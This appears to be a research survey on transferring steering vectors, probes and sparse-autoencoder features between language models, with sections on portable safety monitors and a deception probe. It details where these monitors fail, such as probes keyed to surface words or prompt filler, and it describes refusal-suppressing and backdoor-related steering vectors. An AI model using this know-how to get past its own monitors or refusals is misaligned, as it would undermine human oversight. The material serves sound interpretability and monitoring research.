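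A map converts hidden states, but a steering vector is a change to a hidden state, and a probe scores one. Steering vectors and probes therefore each need their own conversion rule.

Suppose that steering adds a vector δ to A's hidden state. The corresponding state in B moves from M·h_A + b to M·(h_A + δ) + b. The constant cancels, which leaves a change of

M·δ

A steering vector therefore goes through the forward map, without the constant.

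A probe w scores A's hidden state by w·h_A. To use it in B, researchers need to estimate A's hidden state from B's, which takes a reverse map: h_A ≈ N·h_B + c. Substituting this into the score gives

w·h_A ≈ w·(N·h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c

The carried probe is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the reverse map with its rows and columns exchanged. The last term adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the AUROC, but it could change which inputs trigger an alarm with a fixed cut-off.

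For example, suppose B's hidden state is A's with the first coordinate doubled, so (3, 1) in A becomes (6, 1) in B. Adding the steering vector (1, 1) in A gives (4, 2), which corresponds to (8, 2) in B, so the steering vector for B has to be (2, 1). As a probe, (1, 1) gives A's original state a score of 3 + 1 = 4. In B, the probe (0.5, 1) gives the same score, 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4. Using (2, 1) as the probe would give 2 × 6 + 1 = 13, because it would count the first coordinate of A's state four times as heavily as the original probe did.

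The two rules agree when the map is a rotation Q, because the inverse of Q is Qᵀ and transposing that gives Q again. The difference matters only when the map stretches the space, as ridge maps usually do. Chen and colleagues used both rules, and Sadeghi and Becker found that probes transfer well only under the probe rule and steering vectors only under the steering rule. Bello and colleagues depart from the steering rule by adding the map's constant term to each transferred vector, which gives every vector the same offset regardless of its concept.

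The forward and reverse maps are usually fitted by separate regressions. Neither is the exact inverse of the other, and no exact inverse exists when the models have different widths.

### Why a linear map might exist

Nothing in the regression guarantees a good fit. Bello and colleagues offer a reason to expect one, based on the idea that models trained on the same data learn the same features. For each input x, let u(x) be the sum of all the active features, each multiplied by its strength. This sum lies in a universal space with more dimensions than either model has. Each model stores a compressed copy:

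h_A(x) = P_A·u(x) + b_A

h_B(x) = P_B·u(x) + b_B

To get from A to B, one undoes A's compression as far as possible, using a matrix called the pseudoinverse, P_A⁺, and then applies B's compression:

h_B(x) = P_B·P_A⁺·(h_A(x) − b_A) + b_B

This is a linear map plus a constant, with M = P_B·P_A⁺.

The argument assumes that hidden states are sums of features and that both layers activate the same features equally strongly. Bello and colleagues therefore limit their hypothesis to models with the same training data and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The last equation also holds exactly only if A keeps everything that B uses, because the pseudoinverse can't restore what A's compression removed. They do not state this condition. If the universal space had three dimensions, with A keeping the first two and B the last two, A could not supply the third unless it was predictable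 from the first two. A small source model is especially likely to lose something that B uses.

Bello and colleagues compared lists of 16,384 features that other researchers had extracted from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map from the larger model's list to the smaller one's and found a total error of about 114, far below the error for random matrices. But this comparison assumes that both lists have their features in the same order, even though the lists came from separate training runs.

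The error is also about as large as unrelated lists of features would produce. If each feature is a direction of length 1, as is common, the smaller model's list of 16,384 features has a total size of √16,384 = 128. Each feature in the other list has 3,584 numbers, so a regression would explain about 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the variation by chance. The remaining error would be 128·√0.78, or about 113. The random matrices may have produced larger errors because their entries were larger. Better evidence comes from the steering tests, in which vectors carried over from the smaller model changed the larger model's behaviour much as its own vectors did.

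### Stitching two models together

A map fitted by regression can have a low error and still lose information the target model uses. *Stitching* tests for this by running the early layers of one network, then the map, and then the late layers of another. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015 to compare image networks. In 2021, Yamini Bansal and colleagues stitched networks trained for the same task in different ways, with little loss of accuracy, and argued that successful networks learn similar representations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) found the same for networks that differed only in their starting weights, often using only a linear map plus a constant.

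Chen and colleagues applied stitching to three pairs of language models, each from one family and trained on the same data. They fitted a map *up*, from the smaller model to the larger, and a map *down* at the same time. For a token with hidden state *a* in the smaller model and *b* in the larger one, the training loss was

‖up(a) − b‖² + ‖down(b) − a‖² + α‖down(up(a)) − a‖² + α‖up(down(b)) − b‖²

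with each term averaged over the entries of the hidden state. The first two terms reward accurate predictions. The other two reward maps that undo each other, and Chen and colleagues gave them equal weight by setting α to 1.

The table shows how well the stitched models predicted web text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. The percentages compare each stitched model with the model that supplied its late layers.

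| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8%) |

A rise in loss from 3.14 to 3.99 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 4% to just under 2%. This is a large drop, but the stitched model still predicted text far better than random guessing among tens of thousands of tokens.

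Chen and colleagues conclude that the smaller model limits how well a combination predicts text. None of the six combinations did better than the smaller model alone. GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium came within 0.01 of GPT-2 small's own result, as one would expect if the map passed on nearly everything the smaller model had computed. Most of the Pythia and Gemma combinations fell well short of their smaller model's result, so the maps must also have lost or distorted information that the later layers needed.

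Mapping the smaller model's hidden state into the larger model's space and back, then continuing in the smaller model, raised its loss by less than 1%. The reverse round trip raised the larger model's loss by between 1.4% and 13%. The maps were trained directly to make good round trips, and the test doesn't use the other model's layers, so it measures how much information the maps preserve but not whether the other model could use that information.

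### Which features carry over

Chen and colleagues also transferred thousands of features at once using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each feature has one direction that detects it in the hidden state and another that adds it back when the network rebuilds the hidden state. The detecting direction works like a probe, so it goes through the reverse map, and the rebuilding direction works like a steering vector, so it goes through the forward map.

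The transferred dictionaries performed much worse than the originals. The share of variance they did not reconstruct rose from 17 to 52% for Pythia, from 11 to 39% for GPT-2, and from 21 to 42% for Gemma. One reason is that a dictionary from a smaller model can span only as many of the larger model's dimensions as the smaller model has. The transferred dictionaries were still useful as a starting point for training. Initialized this way, the larger Pythia model's autoencoder reached high accuracy with 30 to 50% less computation than one trained from scratch, even counting the computation used to fit the maps.

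To find out which features transfer, researchers separated features that respond to a sentence's structure from those that respond to its meaning. A language model rewrote each test sentence five times, keeping its structure but changing its meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. All others, such as one that responded only to food, counted as semantic.

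For each feature, Chen and colleagues then calculated how much it directly contributed to predicting the actual next token, and correlated these contributions between the two models. Structural features transferred more consistently than semantic features, which tended to transfer either very well or very badly. They suggest that larger models use much of their extra width for increasingly specific meanings, while their representation of basic sentence structure stays similar. The result fits that explanation but does not establish it, because it rests on correlations and because the sorting of features into the two groups depends on how well the rewriting worked.

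Some features with a specific function kept it when transferred from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, and one also gained a new function. Two features linked to the model's confidence, rather than to any particular next word, kept their characteristic properties. Another feature turned down part of an attention layer in both models, but in GPT-2 medium it also had the opposite effect elsewhere.

### One dictionary for two models

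A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for both models instead of transferring one model's dictionary to the other. It takes a pair of hidden states, one from each model, and computes one strength for each feature. It then reconstructs both hidden states from these strengths, using a separate direction for the feature in each model. These pairs of directions translate between the models, but only for features in the dictionary.

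Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders on models with different architectures. Their crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B had 131,072 features. They transferred a direction from Llama to Qwen by finding the shared features most similar to it and taking a weighted average of those features' directions in Qwen. A direction for sycophancy made both models flatter the user in similar ways, although its cosine similarity to the closest single feature was only 0.38.

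Crosscoders can overstate how much two models share. Training favors features that help reconstruct both models' hidden states, so the dictionary fills with shared features first. Jiralerspong and Bricken corrected for this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. The reserved parts included a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

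To check the reserved features, the researchers used a linear map to carry each one to the other model, steered both models with it, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the responses were. Reserved features received the lowest similarity rating more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder did. But in a test on artificial data with known features, reserving space usually also led to more false discoveries. The researchers also set the size of the reserved parts in advance, at 5% in the Llama and Qwen comparison, so it can't be used to measure how much the two models differ.

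### Whether a working stitch means shared representations

Bansal and colleagues had argued that networks with very different representations would fail to stitch. *Model Stitching* (2023) raised the first doubts about this by showing that even distant layers could often be stitched with high accuracy. Each layer had been expected to work only with a few nearby layers, because networks were thought to discard detail as they process an image. The paper still defended stitching as a useful comparison, since the method tests what a representation can do rather than its shape.

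Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, traced the problem to how researchers usually train the map. Most earlier stitching studies adjusted the map until the stitched network gave correct answers. Such a map can produce any input that makes the target's late layers answer correctly, even if that input doesn't resemble the target's normal hidden states.

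Balogh and Jelasity trained ten copies each of two kinds of image network, and asked which layer of a network was most similar to a given layer of the same network. The right choice is the layer itself, but maps trained to make the stitched network answer correctly identified it in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer, a design related to language models. They then trained detectors to recognise abnormal hidden states. In most cases the detectors could completely separate the mapped hidden states from the target network's normal ones, even though the stitched networks remained accurate.

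Maps fitted to predict the target's hidden states directly always identified the right layer in this test, and they produced normal-looking hidden states whenever the stitched network worked well. Chen, Bello, and Sadeghi and Becker all fit their maps this way, so the objection applies less to their results. But Balogh and Jelasity tested only image networks. When they compared separately trained vision transformers, the best method matched corresponding layers in only 35% of cases.

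A second objection is that two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained some networks to recognise handwritten digits by shape and others to recognise only the background colour. They then stitched the two kinds of network together using images in which each digit had its own colour. The colour networks appeared fully compatible with the shape networks, and the stitched networks were more accurate than the shape networks alone.

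In a stricter test, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They gave plain colour patches to a network trained only on colour patches, and a trained map passed its hidden states to a digit classifier. The combination reached 100% accuracy, compared with 99% for the classifier on its normal task. Even ten clusters of random numbers worked in place of a network's hidden states, because the map only had to send each cluster to a place that the classifier associated with the right digit. The researchers also stitched together a network trained on photographs and one trained to recognise bird songs.

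Fitting the map to hidden states would rule out some of these results, since a digit classifier has no sensible hidden states for plain colour patches. It might not rule out the first result. If every 3 in the data is green, a regression can predict one model's direction for "3" from the other model's direction for "green". Similarly, if the passages used to fit a map mention violence only in an angry tone, the map may connect one model's direction for violence with the other's direction for anger. The map could still have a low error on similar passages, but testing the transferred direction on calm descriptions of violence would reveal the mistake.

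Two replies propose ways to fix stitching. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) accepts that the results of Smith and colleagues are misleading. It attributes this to standard stitching not accounting for the input changes that each model is insensitive to, and proposes testing in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also requires a good stitch in both directions. An early layer can always be mapped to a later one, because the layers in between already do this, but the reverse map is likely to fail if those layers discard information.

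A two-way test can detect when one representation contains less information than the other. It may not distinguish a network that recognises digits by colour from one that recognises them by shape if each digit always appears in its own colour, because both representations then contain enough information to identify the digit. Telling the networks apart requires inputs whose colour and shape indicate different digits.

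### Moving whole hidden states

Replacing a whole hidden state is a harder test than transferring one direction, because an error in any part of the state can disrupt the layers that follow. Gorbett and Jana tried it at the end of the network, where it is easiest. They mapped one model's final hidden state to another's and used the second model's output layer to choose the next token. No other layers of the second model run, so this mainly tests whether the two models represent their final predictions in compatible ways.

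On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70% alone and Llama 3 8B scored 58%. Passing Qwen's hidden states to Llama's output layer gave 68%, while passing Llama's hidden states to Qwen's output layer gave 48%. The weakest source, a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, scored 22% alone and 21% with Qwen's output layer. The model that supplied the hidden states therefore limited accuracy here, whereas in Chen and colleagues' stitches the smaller model limited it in both directions.

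Writing whole answers was harder. The best combinations produced coherent text, but human judges rated it 3.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for good unmodified models. Success depended strongly on the tokenizers. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters each, the share of matching tokens had a correlation of 0.90 with text quality. That share was at least 67% in pairs that worked well and at most 24% in pairs that failed. The second model's output layer can only produce its own tokens, which may not fit a hidden state that the first model computed for a different split of the text.

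Gorbett and Jana also mapped hidden states from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model. Accuracy was 0% at all three depths, and they conclude that the models are compatible only in the last one or two layers. But they appear to have sent the mapped states straight to the output layer, skipping the layers in between. Even a model's own middle-layer states may be unreadable that way. Chen and colleagues did run the remaining layers, and their middle-layer stitches kept much of the models' ability to predict text.

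Putting a mapped state into the middle of a running model has given poor results so far. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to pass an intermediate step of reasoning from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one. The mapped states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's hidden states. Yet adding them at low strength made no clear difference to the larger model's answers, and replacing its own states with them made the answers worse. A similarity of 0.97 still leaves an error about a quarter as long as the hidden state itself, which could easily include the information the larger model needed.

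In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found a similar gap between models from different developers. The map was a small neural network, which can also express nonlinear relationships. For three pairs of models, the mapped state for a question was closer to the target's own state for that question than to any of 19 other candidates in 45 to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted mapped states while the target was generating text and checked whether the output resembled the source's question. This worked in 23% of 30 trials with Phi-3-mini as the target, and in none when the inserted state came from a different question. It never worked with Mistral 7B as the target, from either of two source models, although the maps into Mistral were at least as accurate.

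## Carrying probes into another model

A probe is easier to move than a whole hidden state. The target's later layers don't have to process anything new.

Developers already use probes to catch misuse of deployed models, and Bakker and Louizos (2026) wanted to be able to keep a probe when the model changes. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, they tested carrying probes between six chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 7B.

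They used relative representations, which describe each hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs, instead of fitting a map between models. For each input, they joined the model's hidden states from all layers into one list, which has 131,072 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the angle between that list and each anchor's list. With 300 anchors, every input becomes 300 angles whatever the model's width or depth, so a probe trained on one model's angles can score another's. Preparing a new model takes one run over the anchors and no labels.

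### Trivia questions

The trivia probes used hidden states from just before a model answered a multiple-choice question. Some predicted which option the model would choose, and others predicted which was correct.

Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so Bakker and Louizos could also copy ordinary probes directly between them. The copied probes had an average AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.97 on the models they were trained on. Individual scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.70, because an arbitrary direction can correlate with the answer by chance and is as likely to rank the options backwards as forwards. Anchored probes averaged 0.94 on the same pair, so the two models arrange these questions similarly but in different coordinates.

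For each of the six targets, Bakker and Louizos then chose the source probe that worked best on the other source models, without using any labels from the target. The chosen probes kept 99% of the native anchored probes' advantage over guessing when predicting the model's choice, and 91% when predicting the correct option.

The probes for the correct option may work mainly by detecting the answer the model is about to give. The six models were right about 96% of the time on two-option science questions, so a probe that detected the coming answer would nearly always pick the correct option. The main failure fits this explanation. On two-option questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama 3.2 3B was right only 56% of the time, and probes from the other five models had an average AUROC of 0.46 on it. A probe trained on Llama 3.2 3B itself still worked well. Across 36 combinations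 of target model and question set, the transferred probes worked better on more accurate targets (rank correlation 0.98).

### Safety monitoring

For the safety tests, each model answered prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, labelled each prompt-answer pair as safe or unsafe. The probes had to predict these labels from the hidden states of the answer.

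Ordinary probes trained on the target had average AUROCs of 0.965 on BeaverTails and 0.886 on Toxic-chat. Anchored probes trained on the target did almost as well. The table compares these native anchored probes with transferred ones, first for the original six models and then for three models whose families were not used to train or choose the probes.

| Target | BeaverTails, native | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, native | Toxic-chat, transferred |
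|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six models | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

Across the six models, the transferred probes kept 81% of the native probes' advantage over guessing on BeaverTails and 90% on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails results for the three new families are very uncertain because only 1 to 5% of those models' answers were unsafe, or roughly two to ten in a test set of 200. One of OLMo's test sets had no unsafe answers.

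The transferred probes look worse when used to flag unsafe answers. With a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of safe answers, probes trained directly on the target model caught 86% of unsafe answers on BeaverTails and 69% on Toxic-chat. Transferred probes caught 64% and 53%, so on BeaverTails they missed more than twice as many.

Before any selection of sources, probes transferred only modestly better within model families than between them, with an average AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.81. The choice of source model mattered more. Probes from Qwen2.5 7B averaged 0.88 on the other models, while probes from Mistral 7B averaged 0.66. Transfer could also work in only one direction. On BeaverTails, Llama 3.1 8B's anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.83 on Mistral, but Mistral's had only 0.43 on Llama. Bakker and Louizos found no general similarity measure, including CKA, that reliably predicted which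 probes would transfer.

They did find direct evidence of a shared arrangement. They hid the correct pairing of two models' anchors and tried to recover it using only the distances among each model's anchors. This matched 21% of the 600 anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching, though the share fell to 5–10% for models from different families. Probes using these partly wrong matches still had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for correct matches and 0.55 for random ones.

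### A deception probe across three families

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) moved a deception probe between three small models from different families: Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. For 24 facts, Nyoma recorded each model's hidden states when it answered honestly and when it gave a false answer in a role-play. The probes used the similarities of these hidden states to 48 neutral anchors at a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. All six transfers worked, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.98 and an average of 0.933.

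Every lie in this test came from the same role-play template, so the probe might have detected the template. Nyoma added a second format, a bluffing game in which the model must make the user believe something false. The average AUROC was 0.821 when both the model family and the format differed between training and testing, so the probe doesn't depend entirely on the wording of one template. But both formats instruct the model to mislead someone, so the probe could still be detecting that instruction instead of the lie.

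The prompts for lies were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length, probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 collapsed, and the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0. An AUROC near 0 means that almost every padded honest prompt scored above almost every lie, which suggests that the probe responded more to the filler than to the lying. A probe that had only lost the signal would score about 0.5.

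Nyoma treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved because the filler had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3's hidden states and may have caused the failure by itself. The other two families give better evidence, but only for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters that lied because they were prompted to.

### How a surface cue can transfer

Language models have to represent the words they receive, so a probe that detects a word can work in another model even if neither model represents the intended concept. Suppose an alarming word appears in 90% of the harmful requests in a collection and 10% of the harmless ones. A probe that detects only this word ranks a harmful request above a harmless one in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of pairs. In another 18%, both requests or neither contain the word, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.09, or 0.90. If the target model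 also encodes the word, the transferred probe scores 0.90 there too, and if the native probe relies on the same word, recovery is 100%.

*False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious requests mainly learned instructional phrasing and trigger words. The probes were poor at telling malicious text from benign text once these patterns were controlled for.

The same explanation could also account for the safety results of Bakker and Louizos, because Llama Guard assigned the labels from the text alone. A probe that reproduces those labels can still be a useful monitor, but its transfer is weak evidence that the models share a concept of harm. Word cues are less likely to explain the trivia results. The researchers placed the correct option at random, so a probe could not identify its letter from the question alone.

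One way to test whether a probe relies on surface cues is to compare it with a classifier that sees only the text, as Tsatsos did for probes reused on a model's successors. Another is to change the prompt's wording. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the trivia prompt, ordinary probes for the correct option lost 0.11 in AUROC on their own models, while the transferred probes changed by only about 0.01. Moving a probe between models may favour features that are less sensitive to wording, since a quirk of one model is unlikely to help in another. Bakker and Louizos consider this tentative because they tested only one set of prompt changes.

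### Which reasoning steps matter

Transfer was much weaker for a property that is hard to read from the text. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to mathematics problems from five reasoning models. They removed steps from each solution and labelled a step important if the model needed it to reach the right answer. Probes identified the important steps with about 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the steps from the text, reached at most 60%. The probes' predictions were only weakly related to a step's length and position.

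Nikankin and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. They first fed one model's solutions to a second model and trained new probes on the second model's hidden states to predict the first model's labels. These probes were as accurate as probes trained on the first model, so both models' hidden states contain the information needed to predict those labels.

They then kept each trained probe fixed and used a linear map to convert other models' hidden states into the form it was trained on. On one problem set, the probes were 77 to 81% accurate on their own models. Accuracy fell to 68 or 69% between DeepSeek models of different sizes, and to 50 to 67% between model families. The GPT-OSS probe did little better than guessing on any other model.

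Nikankin and colleagues leave open whether the models encode importance differently or the maps lost that information. The mapped hidden states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.98 with the real ones, but the remaining error could include the differences that matter, as in Zhang and Xin's experiment with Pythia.

### Attention heads and truthfulness

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared much smaller parts of models, the parallel units called *heads* that make up the attention part of each layer. They trained a separate probe on each head's output to distinguish truthful answers from made-up ones, given some background text or an image. The probe's accuracy is the head's "truth score". If two models have high scores in the same places, their scores correlate.

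The correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98 between a language model and versions of it that developers had extended to process images. The correlation between the unrelated models Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B was only 0.10. Choi and colleagues then rotated Vicuna's probes to match Mistral's as closely as possible and tested them on Mistral's heads. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.31 with those of Mistral's own probes.

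They attribute the weak match largely to differing coordinates, but a correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores. They also fitted the rotation to Mistral's own probes, which may have produced some of the improvement.

The comparison could also give a low score to two models that have equivalent truthfulness heads in different positions. Reordering the heads within a layer, together with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head in a Vicuna layer to match the fifth head in the corresponding Mistral layer. The rotation does not correct for this, because it changes coordinates within heads but does not reorder them.

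### What separates strong from weak transfer

The strongest results are for labels that can largely be read from the input text or the model's upcoming answer. The lies in Nyoma's study followed an explicit instruction, and many of Bakker and Louizos's trivia probes predicted an answer that the model was about to give. The importance of a reasoning step is much harder to tell from the text, and probes for it lost most of their advantage over guessing when moved between model families.

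Anchored probes compare whole hidden states, so the two models don't need to order their heads or coordinates the same way. Reading every layer is not essential. Bakker and Louizos got similar results from a single layer at a well-chosen depth, and Nyoma also used one layer.

Transfer also depends on how the models are compared. Bakker and Louizos took their anchors from the same collections as the probe's training data, which helps the angles capture differences relevant to the task. Probes that were small neural networks were sensitive to how the angles were scaled. When the target model's angles were scaled with the source model's averages and spreads, these probes had AUROCs of 0.58 on BeaverTails and 0.63 on Toxic-chat. Scaling with averages and spreads from the target's own anchors raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.78, but barely affected linear probes. Nikankin and colleagues also used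 small neural networks as probes, which may have made their transfers more fragile.

Shared training data probably helps as well. Chen and colleagues used a linear map to apply probes from the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to the 160-million-parameter one, which was trained on the same corpus. On average across eight classification tasks, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. These studies differ in models, concepts and methods, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributes.

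### Encoding a concept and using it

When a probe transfers, the target's hidden states contain information that predicts the label, and the map or anchors place it where the source probe can use it. Transfer is stronger evidence of similarity than the success of a new probe trained on the target, because a new probe could succeed wherever the information was located.

Bakker and Louizos trained probes on four models to predict, from the first 128 tokens of a mathematical solution, whether the final answer would be correct. Among those four models, transferred probes had an AUROC of 0.780, practically the same as ordinary probes trained on the target. On GPT-OSS 20B, the transferred probes scored 0.52, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.79. GPT-OSS therefore encoded the information, but not where the other models' probes measured it. Unlike the other models, GPT-OSS processes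 each token with only a few of its many "expert" subnetworks, but Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether this caused the failure.

A probe may transfer successfully to a model that doesn't use the information the probe detects. In the first test by Nikankin and colleagues, one model's hidden states revealed which steps of a solution mattered to another model, even though the first model had not helped write the solution.

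To test whether Qwen2.5 1.5B uses such a direction, Nyoma added the mean difference between lies and honest answers to its hidden states. The model gave no plausible false answers about the eight test facts, and many of its answers were incoherent. Nyoma had at first counted all eight as lies because they lacked the correct word. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying never made it answer truthfully. A monitor can still use such a direction, but whether steering vectors transfer has to be tested separately. Sadeghi and Becker did this on the same pairs of models they used for their probes.

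## Carrying steering vectors into another model

A steering vector has to change what the target model does, whereas a probe can work even if the model doesn't use the information it detects. Researchers add the vector to the hidden state at one layer, so it has an effect only if later layers respond to the change. Errors in the map also do more damage to a steering vector, because they push the target's hidden states in an unintended direction instead of just making a probe's scores less accurate. A carried vector that produces the intended change is therefore stronger evidence that the models are similar than an accurate carried probe, provided that control vectors of equal size don't produce the same change.

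### The first transfers

The earliest transfers relied on the output layer, where separately trained models are easiest to match. Each token there has an *output vector*, a fixed list of weights whose dot product with the final hidden state gives the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. When two models share many tokens, researchers can pair thousands of these vectors and fit a map between them without running any text. In 2023, Chi Han and colleagues introduced LM-Steer, which alters a model's style by applying a learned linear change to its output vectors. They transferred this change to other models with a linear map between the two sets of vectors. Andrew Lee and colleagues (2025) found that similarities between models' token vectors partly persist in their hidden states, and used a map fitted on token vectors to transfer ordinary steering vectors between models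 of different widths.

Bello and colleagues fitted their map on hidden states instead and tested it on refusal in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the difference between the mean hidden states for 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, added it at a range of strengths while the model answered harmful requests, and had GPT-4.1 rate each answer as harmful or harmless. The carried vector had about the same effect as the native one, whichever of the two models it came from. But each point on their curves averages only 15 answers, which gives a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the test could miss moderate differences. They also chose layers where steering already worked in both models.

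In a second test, the 9B model answered two-choice questions about its own behaviour, and Bello and colleagues recorded the difference between the two answers' scores. On most tasks, the differences from runs with the native vector correlated highly with those from runs with the carried one. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same model answered the same questions in both sets of runs, so the differences would correlate even if neither vector did anything.

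*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reports successful transfers of vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off. According to concurrent work by Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group mainly used a nonlinear map and had mixed or negative results with linear ones. The group also fitted the map on the same data that produced the steering vectors, which may have helped the map preserve those concepts.

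When the map between models is nonlinear, the change in the target that corresponds to a steering vector depends on the starting hidden state, whereas a linear map gives the same vector for every input. Successful steering through a nonlinear map therefore doesn't show that one fixed direction in the source corresponds to one fixed direction in the target.

Chen and colleagues took vectors that change the language a model answers in and moved them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each language in a collection of European Parliament debates, they took the mean difference between 100 passages in that language and the matching English ones. To steer, they set each hidden state's component along this direction to its average for text in the target language. They tested the vectors on 163 prompts, none of which asked for an answer in another language.

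Averaged over all languages, the carried vectors made the models switch language. But recovery for individual languages clustered near 0% and near 100%, so the average describes few of them well. More common languages tended to transfer better, possibly because Chen and colleagues fitted the map on general web text, which contains little text in the rarer languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

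Chen and colleagues also recalculated the average used for steering by running text in the new language through the target model. They took only the direction from the source model and got the strength from the target.

### The choice of strength

Recovery can mislead if researchers measure both effects at only one strength. Suppose a native vector produces 40% refusals at strength 1 and 80% at strengths 2 and 4, while a carried vector produces 20%, 40% and 80% at the same strengths. Recovery is 50% at strengths 1 and 2 but 100% at strength 4. The carried vector can produce the full effect, but it needs twice the strength.

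*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) compares the effect of the same steering vector in ordinary chat and in a tool-using agent. In all five cases Pinto could score, the ratio of the two effects was above 1 at some steering strengths and below 1 at others, so the choice of strength determined which setting showed the larger effect. For one vector in Qwen2.5 7B, the ratio ranged from about 10 to 0.8. Stronger steering can also destroy the effect. In OLMo 2 7B, a vector for inducing refusal had nearly its full effect in the agent at strength 30 but almost none at strength 43, by which point the output had become incoherent. Pinto compared two settings rather than two models, but recovery is also a ratio of two effects, so it has the same weakness. A win rate at a chosen strength, the measure Ayushi Agarwal (2026) used according to Pinto, also depends on which strength is chosen.

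Some researchers choose the steering strength separately for each target model. *VERS* (2026) did this when it transferred, from the smallest Qwen3 model it studied to larger ones, a direction that shortens a model's reasoning. Such a test can show that a transferred direction works in the target, but not that the same strength suits both models.

### A direction for every word

Building a steering vector usually requires example texts for each concept. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) instead uses the *Jacobian lens*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. For any word and layer, the lens finds the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word, either next or later in the text.

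It starts from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final hidden state changes when each number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. This table varies with the text, so Murphy and Brostow averaged it over many positions and passages to get one matrix J for each layer. If *u* is a word's output vector, the word's direction at that layer is

v = Jᵀu

Adding a small vector δ to the earlier hidden state changes the word's score by about *v*·δ. For a given length, δ raises the score most when it points along *v*.

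For example, suppose the later layers turn a hidden state (a, b) into (2b, a), and a word's score is the first number in that output. The score is then 2b, and the Jacobian lens gives the direction (0, 2). Increasing b by 1 raises the score by 2, while changing a has no effect on it. In a real model, the direction predicts changes in the score only approximately, because the layers are not linear and J is an average over many texts.

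The lens gives both models a direction for each of thousands of words, so researchers can match the directions by word. Murphy and Brostow found 13,369 English words that are single tokens in all five of the model families they studied. They fitted a rotation from the source model's directions to the target's on some of these words and tested it on others. If the direction for a left-out word, such as "elephant", makes nearly the same angles with the fitted words' directions in both models, the rotation that lines up the fitted words will also move the source's direction for "elephant" close to the target's.

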